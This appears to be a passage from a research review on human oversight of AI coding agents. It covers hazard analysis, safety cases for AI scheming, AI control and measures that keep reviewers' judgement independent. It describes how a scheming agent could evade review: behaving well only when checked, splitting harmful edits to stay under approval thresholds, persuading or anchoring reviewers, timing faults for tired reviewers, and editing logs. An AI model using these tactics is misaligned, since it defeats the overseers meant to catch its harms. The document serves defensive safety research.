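The catch rate doesn't account for timing, so a harmful action counts as caught even if the customer records left the company an hour earlier. Barrett and colleagues add that when a system acts faster than people can respond, people must predict its actions instead of reacting to them, and they are likely to predict a complex AI system's actions poorly.

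### Who may expand and who may withdraw

Decisions are more likely to be slow if nobody knows who is entitled to make them. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps using System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for checking a system's design while it is still a written plan. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so the researchers wrote one from sources such as the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then checked whether each command had someone to give it and feedback to guide it, and whether the responsibilities fitted together.

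The analysis found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent, across 21 control relationships. The sources were fairly detailed about monitoring and technical restrictions but much vaguer about who is in charge of them. For example, they describe a list of commands that an agent may run without identifying who writes or maintains the list. Code reviewers do not make up for this omission, because they judge one change at a time. A hundred small exceptions could each pass review and together give the agent more authority than anyone would have granted at once.

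Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer may expand a model's deployment by allowing temporary internal use before its full audit is complete, but they found no named authority who could reduce deployment. The sources mention that a model can be paused or restricted if confidence in it falls, but do not identify who can do this.

The finding is narrower than it sounds, because the same safety officer also makes the company's "scaling decisions", which in the researchers' table include restricting the scope of deployment. The missing element is a named person who can withdraw a model already in use because confidence in it has fallen. This gap is still important, since withdrawing a model is the decision most likely to be urgent.

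A company may well have given someone this power without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues therefore say that companies should disclose or explain each gap, but do not claim that it exists in practice. For most of these gaps, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has assigned the responsibility or forgotten to.

### How working controls wear down

STPA and STECA start from how a system is supposed to be controlled, whereas the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from everyday work. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel published its basic principles in 2004 and consolidated them in a 2012 book, according to guidance from ICAO (2024), the UN civil aviation agency. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* explains that working conditions never completely match what was specified, so people adjust what they do. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but sometimes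 ordinary variations in several activities reinforce one another (the "resonance" in the name) and cause an accident.

Carlucci and colleagues divided the coding work into four main activities. A developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, human review and tests determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring system checks for suspicious behaviour. Two background activities are providing computing infrastructure and setting policy. The researchers then asked what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their normal range at the same time, and described four patterns. Two build up over weeks or months, one can begin overnight, and one can arise in any single review.

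In correlated drift, the same pressures weaken every safeguard together. The company grants permission exceptions and does not withdraw them. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself.

The combined effect can be much larger than any single decline. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 20% of harmful changes, so that 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three. If each safeguard drifts until it misses 40%, then 6.4% (0.4³) get through, which is eight times as many. An audit of any one safeguard would show only that its miss rate had doubled.

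Barrett and colleagues describe a similar decay, in which weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several at once. They warn that organisations may read a period without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary. They also cite Leveson's argument that investigators should examine why the controls were allowed to weaken, since fixing only the triggering event leaves the other weaknesses in place.

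The sudden pattern occurs when a company installs a new model. The agent's behaviour changes immediately, while the monitoring thresholds and review requirements are still set for the previous one. This leads directly to the mismatch between safeguards and autonomy that the STPA analysis identified.

In another pattern, the agent's mistakes can slowly feed back into its work through the company's code. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, then reads them as context for later tasks. If it wrongly assumes that a payment function can ignore refunds, it may also write a test that expects refunds to be ignored. Later reviewers may assume the test is right about what the function should do, and correct code will then appear broken.

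Carlucci and colleagues call the last pattern rationale-anchored review. The reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together. Someone who reads the explanation before the code, or alongside it, tends to check whether the code does what the agent says and may not ask whether it should do that at all. For example, the developer approves the new settings line because it fits the agent's summary. The researchers argue that this anchoring affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. If they are right, hiring more reviewers would reduce the backlog caused by drift but would not make any one review more independent.

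The trial in which an agent determined most of the analysts' choices makes this plausible, although those analysts were choosing between defensible options, not looking for faults in code. Carlucci and colleagues did not measure the effect and say its severity in practice is unknown.

The analysts dropped a pattern in which an agent leaks data through the side effects of its work, because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They dropped another because it amounted to ordinary software-quality management.

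### How much weight the findings can bear

FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen, so the four patterns are hypotheses about AI companies. Testing them would require records over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time taken to act on an alert, and how fast the agent's output grows compared with reviewers' capacity. The researchers recommend that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could reveal weak points.

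They also did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, because public information could not support such estimates. That was sensible, but it means a safety team with time for one project cannot use the list to decide whether to shorten its stop procedure or clear out old permissions.

The results also depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop to the mismatch between safeguards and autonomy. Another hazard on their list, that the agent works faster than people can detect problems and intervene, seems to fit at least as well, but they do not link the stop to it. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

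A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance grouped them into the general types in their final list. The researchers caution that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Checking the scenarios a model produces does not reveal the ones it left out, so the researchers could have made the kind of omission error they were looking for. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

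Carlucci and colleagues write that none of their findings would have emerged from tests of the model alone. That is true, but finding problems that such tests miss is easy, because the tests do not cover who may withdraw a model or how reviewers read its explanations. Experienced staff might have listed many of the same problems in an afternoon, and Bainbridge had described several of them in 1983. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found everything that older methods found, and more. But they are leading proponents of STPA, and their handbook predates today's AI agents. Nobody seems to have compared STPA with a good unstructured discussion of the same AI system.

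### A different cause for the same delay

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already applied STPA to a similar agent, which does research inside an AI company and may try to send sensitive code to outsiders. Automated monitors check the agent's work and refer suspicious cases to a human auditor. Mylius took this set-up from an earlier sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

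This analysis also includes a late shutdown that faster alerts would not prevent, because the feedback arrives on time. The team detects an attempt to send out data but delays the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important project. Staff convince themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule research managers.

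Carlucci and colleagues list the drawbacks of acting as a general cause and connect them to a safety team that never stops the agent, but not to one that stops it late. Mylius worked out only one example of a late shutdown and did not explore slow feedback as its cause. Neither analysis was meant to be exhaustive, but the difference shows that an analyst using a systematic method can easily miss a cause that another finds obvious.

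Mylius also considers an auditor whom the agent persuades to approve malicious work. This requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel for the agent's arguments to reach them. The risk is greater when the same auditor reviews the agent repeatedly and when the auditor's decisions get no second check. The channel also makes rationale-anchored review possible. An agent can use it to mislead the auditor deliberately, but an honest agent that has misunderstood its task can also get faulty work approved through it.

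Mylius recommends STPA as a check on existing methods, and does not claim that only STPA could have identified these causes. The main evidence that the effort is manageable comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software, and one of the two people who reported it co-wrote the STPA handbook.

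### When the agent has a model of its reviewer

A boiler has no beliefs about its operator. In a standard control loop, the feedback depends on the state of the thing being controlled and on the quality of the sensors. An AI agent may also have learned what its reviewer looks at and what they tend to approve. Its summary can then depend on both:

feedback = f(state of the work, the agent's expectations about the reviewer)

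The same reassuring summary could therefore accompany sound work or work that the agent expects the reviewer to reject if described accurately.

Carlucci and colleagues do not consider agents that work against their overseers in their FRAM analysis, because FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The four patterns can occur without such an agent, so they are relevant even to people who doubt that agents would act this way. But the analysis cannot show how such an agent would exploit the patterns, though drift would help the agent even if it did nothing to cause it.

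STPA can account for deception more fully. Barrett and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, and state that the AI may have its own model of that person. Their table of prompts is meant to help analysts find problems specific to AI. One prompt is that the person may believe tests have shown that an AI is aligned when it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Others are that the AI may be more capable than its overseers think, and that it may obey commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals.

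In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag conversations that suggest someone is planning a bombing. Staff check samples of what it flags and what it ignores. If the agent behaves well only on the work it predicts they will check, the samples will make its performance look better than it is. Staff will then see no reason to intervene, even though they sampled as planned.

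In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, the agent controls only the company's code. An analyst could also draw the agent as a controller of the reviewer, with its explanation as the command and the reviewer's approval as the feedback. Barrett and colleagues mention a related idea, "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people meant to control it. Adding an arrow from the agent to the reviewer would at least make analysts ask what happens if an explanation is missing, misleading or badly timed.

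STPA does not use probabilities. It counts a hazard if it would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, so analysts do not have to guess how often an agent would attack a particular weakness. But a list of scenarios does not show which weakness an adaptive agent would choose, or which it would attack next after the company fixed that one. Inspection games can address those questions only for situations simple enough to put into equations. Mylius recommends repeating the analysis after each round of fixes, which would reveal some of the new weaknesses the fixes create.

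In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) tested how well the security version of STPA prepares people for an opponent who plans. Defenders used it to protect an imagined swarm of surveillance drones with AI components and one human operator. The opposing team used an adapted version of the method, with incomplete knowledge of the system, and proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 of the 21 at least partly succeeded. The defenders also had not listed one of the attackers' hazards, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

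Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks, and the ten attacks the defenders did foresee support this. But there was only one exercise, no team used another method for comparison, and some of the defences still needed practical testing. The attackers were also outsiders. An agent inside the system might have more information about the defences than these attackers had, and the defenders would rely on it for some of their own information.

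Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI systems far more capable than people. There is a partial precedent, since STPA has been used on organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. But an AI system could differ from such an organisation in how fast it acts and how widely it could deceive. They argue that trying to draw a control structure could be useful even if no effective one is possible, because the attempt could show the designers that they should not build the system.

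## How safety cases and AI control treat the human reviewer

A company can use hazard analysis to list ways its AI agent could cause harm, and a safety case to justify its decision to use the agent. A safety case consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, evidence for the claim, and an argument connecting the two. The argument often includes a human reviewer, and its conclusion can depend on how well that person performs.

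### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the payment company claims that its coding agent will not expose customer records. As evidence, it offers a log showing that developers rejected 48 of 50 harmful commands it had planted. The argument linking the log to the claim must give reasons to think that the planted commands resemble ones the agent might propose, and that developers check their ordinary work as carefully as they checked these commands.

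In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a reason why an argument might fail. In this example, one defeater is that the developers knew about the test. The company can answer it by repeating the test without telling the developers in advance, or it can openly accept the remaining doubt. If it does neither, the log may not support the claim, even if it is accurate.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their experiment with coding agents that no single measure, whether a person's activity, their confidence or the correctness of the final work, is enough on its own to show whether they are really overseeing the agent. A log showing that developers ran tests and felt sure of the results would therefore be weak evidence of how many faults they catch.

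### Three arguments about scheming

An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A developer can argue in three ways that the risk of an AI system scheming and causing a catastrophe is small. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot scheme, or that it lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe even if it does. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the system is not inclined to scheme, citing how it was trained or tests that would have revealed the tendency. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the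 system tried to cause it.

Balesni and colleagues treat inability and control as the core arguments. They use alignment only as a supporting argument because they consider the science behind it too immature. They also warn that numerical estimates of these factors would very likely be badly calibrated, so the formula is mainly a way to organise the reasoning.

Only the control argument explicitly relies on safeguards, but the other arguments also involve people. In the summary by Balesni and colleagues, a system that cannot scheme is safe because its harmful behaviour is "easy to catch", so someone or something has to catch it. An alignment argument based on tests needs accurate monitoring for models that only pretend to behave well. Only the argument that a system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards needs no reviewer once the system is in use. Balesni and colleagues expect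 inability arguments to become harder to make as systems take on more complex tasks.

### Where people enter a control argument

A control argument for the payment agent might have these steps:

| Step in the argument | What a person must notice, understand or do |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the files and commands its work requires | Understand which permissions are dangerous, and withdraw old exceptions |
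| An automated monitor flags suspicious sessions | Notice if the monitor stops flagging the right ones |
| A reviewer opens the flagged sessions promptly | Notice the alert |
| The reviewer recognises a harmful change | Understand what the change does |
| The company stops the agent and reverses the change before the damage is permanent | Act, and have the authority to act |
| Trials in which people played a hostile agent showed that these safeguards work | Understand how far the trials resembled ordinary work |
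| The company repeats the trials when the agent or its work changes | Notice the change, and act on it |

Every step depends on a person somewhere, even the steps that software carries out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor flags 90% of harmful changes, the reviewer recognises 80% of those, and the company stops 95% of the recognised ones in time. The safeguards then prevent about 68% of harmful changes, and 32% get through. If the reviewer's recognition rate falls from 80% in the trials to 40% after months of routine work, the share that gets through roughly doubles to 66%, even though the agent and the monitor have not changed.

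Balesni and colleagues list three main assumptions behind a control argument. The people who play the hostile system in the trial must be better at subverting the safeguards than the real system, both sides must have reasons to do their jobs properly, and the safeguards must remain effective throughout deployment. A reviewer whose attention fades would violate the third assumption, but Balesni and colleagues give the example of the model being stolen or tampered with.

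### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people use and oversee it. DeepMind used tests on simplified tasks to argue that the model did not have both.

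*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They read DeepMind's paper separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then checked each step of the argument, modelled the system it seemed to cover, worked out routes to severe harm, and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for why the conclusion might not follow. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who write a safety case.

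The reviewers found that DeepMind had left important terms undefined. It did not specify how much harm counts as "severe", or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind tested the language model, but a working agent also has memory, tools, permissions, monitors and human overseers. Any of these could change what information the model has or what it can do unnoticed.

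Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests also checked for essentially the same behaviour, and only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

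DeepMind's safety case relies on human oversight to support its claim that a model would need great stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm, and that it would work at least as well on an AI system. The safety case describes its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph asserting it.

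They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers adopted for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeds it. Both were accidents, so neither shows an overseer failing to stop a saboteur. But if ordinary checks let through an honest mistake of that size, they might also let through a deliberate change that looked like one.

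In a counter-case about oversight, Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically read, and can run as many copies that all fail in the same way. Human reviewers are also subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. They report that in DeepMind's own tests, models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

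This objection would undermine the conclusion even if every test result were correct. The tests can show at most that the model is bad at stealth, which prevents severe harm only to the extent that overseers notice its harmful actions and stop them. The reviewers conclude that the safety case does not justify its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, but they do not conclude that it would.

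One route to harm the reviewers considered does not require a hostile AI system. Staff give a reliable system more work and check it less, until nobody understands the result well enough to recognise a serious fault. The reviewers called this "highly plausible" without strong oversight. They rated the chance of a misaligned model deliberately weakening its developer's safeguards as low to moderate, though rising. Both ratings are judgements from group discussion, not measured frequencies. Either route could leave weak defences for a later, more capable model to exploit.

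The review has limits. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it as exploratory research, and they held it to the stricter standard of a deployment decision. Their contact with DeepMind was brief, and DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. They did not measure how well Google's staff review AI-written work, so their doubts about oversight rest on general evidence. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British research centre for safe AI, also finds significant limitations in alignment researchers' safety cases.

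### When an AI helps to write the safety case

The people who write, review and approve safety cases can defer to AI systems too. A model might draft the argument, summarise the test logs or write the tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. That evidence is now weaker, because AI can produce a coherent document that nobody involved fully understands.

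Some deference is unavoidable, since an executive cannot reconstruct every test. The study therefore allows "warranted deference", in which decision-makers identify the parts of the case they cannot reconstruct, explain what those parts contribute to the argument, and give reasons for trusting whoever produced them. They also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. To check their understanding, an expert might plant an error in the case for them to find, or ask what would follow if the oversight were unreliable. The researchers designed these checks but have not tried them. They also leave open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technology chief who relies on a research head who relies on the safety engineers.

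They tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case but could not, because its conclusion depended on DeepMind's own oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. The researchers argue that the supposed inability case was "in fact a control case". They add that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

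RobotCorp's safety case gives no weight to anything the agent writes, including its comments and descriptions of changes, unless someone confirms it independently. This rule is hard to apply to tests the agent writes, because they are both evidence about its code and part of its output. If the payment agent had written the test that its repair now passes, passing it would be much weaker evidence that refunds work.

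The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below one in 10,000. Half of that allowance goes to harm from human malice, and a quarter each to the agent's mistakes and to scheming. To support that figure from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, a company would need about 30,000 comparable three-month deployments with no unacceptable harm. RobotCorp must therefore rely on several layers of protection, including physical limits on the robots, and on arguments about how the layers work together. The researchers list the target's lack of any derivation as an open weakness. By the end, they had changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in safeguards and evidence.

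### What AI control assumes

Researchers in AI control assume that a system may be hostile, even if they do not believe it is. This lets a company argue for using a system without first proving that its intentions are good, which current methods cannot do reliably. The company instead relies on limiting what the system can access, monitoring what it does, and having people review selected cases.

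Balesni and colleagues consider it impractical for trusted people to check every action an AI system takes, because there may be a very large number of them. A short run of actions might also be enough for a catastrophe. People therefore mostly see the actions that a monitor refers to them. This directs their attention to the most suspicious cases, but the quality of their review then depends on the monitor, and they may miss the same things it does.

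Assuming that an agent may be hostile also limits how much its good record can justify trusting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, while matching oversight to how risky and reversible each action is. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention if an agent makes only honest mistakes, but a hostile agent could get the same relaxation by behaving well until the stakes were high. Matching oversight to risk limits the damage only if people keep reviewing dangerous actions, however good the agent's record is.

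### Three fields and their assumptions about people

A reviewer's catch rate depends on at least three things:

catch rate = *c*(kind of action, time, reviewer's experience with the system)

Automation-bias research, hazard analysis and AI control each tend to study part of this relationship and hold the rest constant.

| Field | Usual source of trouble | Usual assumption about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
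| Automation-bias research | Honest errors by the system | Checks less as trust grows or attention fades |
| Hazard analysis | Ordinary variation and gradual drift | Changes with workload, authority and company pressures |
| AI control | A system that may choose its errors | Often catches a fixed share of what they examine |

Research on automation bias gives strong reasons to doubt that a human reviewer's catch rate is fixed, although assuming so makes a control argument easier to calculate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a safety case that used their average catch rate would overstate the protection against an agent that acted late in a session.

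Studies of automation bias usually have the opposite limitation, because the errors they present to reviewers do not adapt to them. The defects in the coding experiment were the same wherever participants looked. Even the experiment on scalable oversight by Recchia and colleagues used answers from a model that was simply wrong some of the time. Exceptions include the Anthropic trial with statistical analysts and the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, in which the AI system had a hidden preference and tried to persuade people to adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues connect declining attention with an agent that exploits it, but they argue for this connection and do not test it in an experiment.

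Hazard analysts mostly describe safeguards that weaken without anyone intending it. Carlucci and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that work against their overseers from the part of their study on everyday work. But Mylius applied hazard analysis to a hostile agent and questioned whether the human auditing it would resist persuasion. In their earlier study of loss of control, Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case come closest to connecting the unintended weakening of safeguards with a hostile AI, since they describe people relaxing their defences and a later model exploiting this.

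Some control researchers also account for variation in the reviewer's performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes operators' thinking speed, expertise, attention to detail and reliability as natural limits on which systems people could control, and lists measuring such limits as a research problem. The set-up that Mylius analysed regularly tests the human auditor, for example with simulated attacks, so the company would not have to assume that the auditor stays as good as on the first day. *LLM Wardens* (2026) also departs from the usual design. A second AI system watches the conversation between a user and an agent, warns the user if the agent may be trying to persuade them, and suggests how to respond. It cannot block anything, so the user still decides, but the design assumes that an agent's words can change the user's judgement.

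*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* models a game in which both the system and its auditor can change their behavior. But the auditor checks less only because checking is no longer worthwhile, whereas a human reviewer may also be tired, out of practice or persuaded by the agent's explanation.

Researchers have studied reviewers whose performance changes over time, AI systems that adapt, and some combinations of the two. It is harder to find a control safety case that uses measurements of how often reviewers catch failures, shows how that rate changes over weeks in which the system works well, and tests it against a system that chooses when and where to fail. Without those measurements, whoever writes the safety case has to guess how far reviewers' performance in a short trial will carry over to daily use.

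RobotCorp's safety case includes a plan for part of this work. It sets a target for the share of planted hostile changes that the whole review process must stop, rather than assuming, as DeepMind does, that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees. The process must meet this target against an opponent who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the review procedures in full. Barrett and colleagues also propose a trial that would compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who do not, and record whether catch rates fall as reviewers work through more changes. Nobody has run the trial, and the proposal does not specify who would choose the faults. If the researchers spread them evenly, the trial could measure fatigue and the influence of explanations, but it would overstate how well reviewers would do against an agent that saved its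 faults for the end of the day.

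## Measures that keep the reviewer's judgement independent

The payment company can change what its developers see, what they approve and how often they work without the agent, to keep their attention from fading. For each change, the company needs to know whether developers will miss fewer accidental faults, and whether the change will still help if the agent adapts to it. For example, requiring a second person to read any edit longer than 50 lines would catch some accidental faults, but the agent could adapt by splitting a harmful edit into shorter ones.

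Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen measures in six groups: friction that makes people think before they decide, choices about which decisions reach a person, monitoring of the review itself, training, scheduling, and the design of the reviewer's role. Most come from earlier research. The two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. Researchers seem to have tested few of the measures on people who supervise AI agents.

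| Measure | Does it help with accidental faults? | Does it still help if the system adapts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before seeing the system's | Partly, in one experiment | Partly, since the system can argue against that view |
| Questions about the system's plan | Uncertain | Not if the system writes the questions |
| Evidence from outside the system | Probably, if reviewers look at it | Yes, while the system cannot alter it |
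| Fewer, weightier approvals | Probably | Only if the system cannot make a major action look minor |
| Planted errors | Probably | Only if they include the faults the system would choose |
| Random audits | Yes, but after the fact | Yes, if it cannot predict them |
| Rotation and second reviewers | Mixed evidence | Yes, for weaknesses particular to one reviewer |
| Practice without AI | Plausible, but little tested | Yes |
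| Automated screening | Yes | Less, if the system learns what the screen misses |

### Forming a view first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they can proceed, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

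Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
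| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But it recovered less than half of the performance they had lost to the AI's errors, and on the questions the AI got wrong, they would still have done better with no AI.

Forcing did not improve results overall. The averages imply that people with forcing did about five percentage points worse than the explanation group when the AI was right, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, forcing prevents more mistakes than it causes only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. For forcing to be worthwhile with an agent that is wrong once in 100 changes, missing a fault would have to be about 26 times as harmful as wrongly overruling a sound change. That could easily be true of a dangerous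 permission, but not of a badly named variable.

Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button. In the Anthropic trial with statistical analysts, participants who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent disagreed, which may explain the result. Written first opinions still let an auditor see what reviewers thought before reading the agent's case and how often they changed their minds after reading it. If the company stores these opinions out of the agent's reach, the agent cannot rewrite them.

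People tended to trust and like a design less the more it helped them catch the AI's errors. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore unknowingly remove the features that help reviewers catch errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The difference was clearest on the full task, where forcing raised the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 recruits, who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. The experiment may therefore overstate how much forcing would help at work, where careless reviewers are a large part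 of the problem.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step were different, and a third had to do both. A fourth group had no such questions.

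The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but only its difference from the what-if group was statistically significant. Answering both sets of questions did not help more. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose these measures by popularity.

It is unclear whether the assumptions group gave more accurate feedback than the group without questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback. The harder tasks also came out as the easier ones, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

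The AI model GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. This is convenient if its errors are accidental, although the questions may contain the same misunderstandings as the plans. An agent working against the review would list only harmless assumptions. The company should therefore write the important questions itself, starting with whether a change affects what the agent may do without asking.

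### Evidence from outside the system

A good question achieves little if the agent also supplies the evidence for the answer. The developer can instead get the list of edited files from version-control software, which records every change to the code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. Software can make that comparison every time. If the summary mentions three files and the log shows four, the developer knows to open the fourth without guessing the agent's motives.

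Reviewers need more than access to the evidence to judge independently. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the faulty aid's wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. The approval screen could show the changed settings first, and the agent's explanation only after the developer has recorded a decision. This should reduce anchoring, but it is unclear by how much.

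This measure works well against an agent that adapts, as long as the agent cannot edit the log or choose what goes into it. In the UK incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless once someone questioned it. The company should keep the log on a system that the agent has no permission to change.

An intact log may show that the agent contacted an outside server but not why. A day's work can also fill thousands of lines, so someone has to choose which ones to read, and if the agent chooses them, the evidence is no longer independent.

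### Fewer and weightier approvals

Reading all of an AI's output is tiring, even for experts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

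Reviewers in the study preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to decide borderline cases. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but those are not necessarily where the errors are. The study examined reviewers' experiences and needs, so it does not show which approach catches the most errors.

A company faces the same choice with a coding agent's approval prompts. A developer who spends an hour a day on 240 prompts also has 15 seconds for each. Cutting the number to ten would allow six minutes each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's rules send 90% of harmful actions to the developer, who has time to recognise 60% of them. The catch rate would be 54%, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's paid testers. Even if the developer recognised only 20%, the catch rate would be 18%.

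A company can specify in advance what an agent may do alone, require explicit verification before a consequential step, or have the agent finish a unit of work and present all the changes together. Reviewing changes together helps people notice small ones that add up to something larger. But nobody looks until the agent has finished, so this approach suits work the company can undo.

An agent that adapts would try to keep its harmful actions below the threshold at which they need approval. This would be easy if the rules depended on the size of a change or the agent's own rating of its risk, and harder if they depended on what the action can affect. For example, any edit to the settings file should need approval, even if it adds only one line and the agent calls it routine.

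### Planted errors and audits

A company can plant known faults in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The faults must be harmless, as in Anthropic's test, because some reviewers will approve them.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. If one change in 1,000 is faulty and a developer reviews 50 a day, they will see about one fault in a working month. Planting one fault a day raises the total to about 21. The closest evidence that this would help comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed more silent defects after learning how well they had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

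A company needs many planted errors to measure anyone's catch rate. If a developer catches five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. A month of planted errors can therefore give a useful estimate of a team's catch rate but a very unreliable comparison between two developers.

That uncertainty strengthens the objection that measuring reviewers is surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues accept that it is surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. Developers can leave the page open while they do something else if the company tracks how long reviews take, or reject harmless edits if it tracks how often they disagree with the agent.

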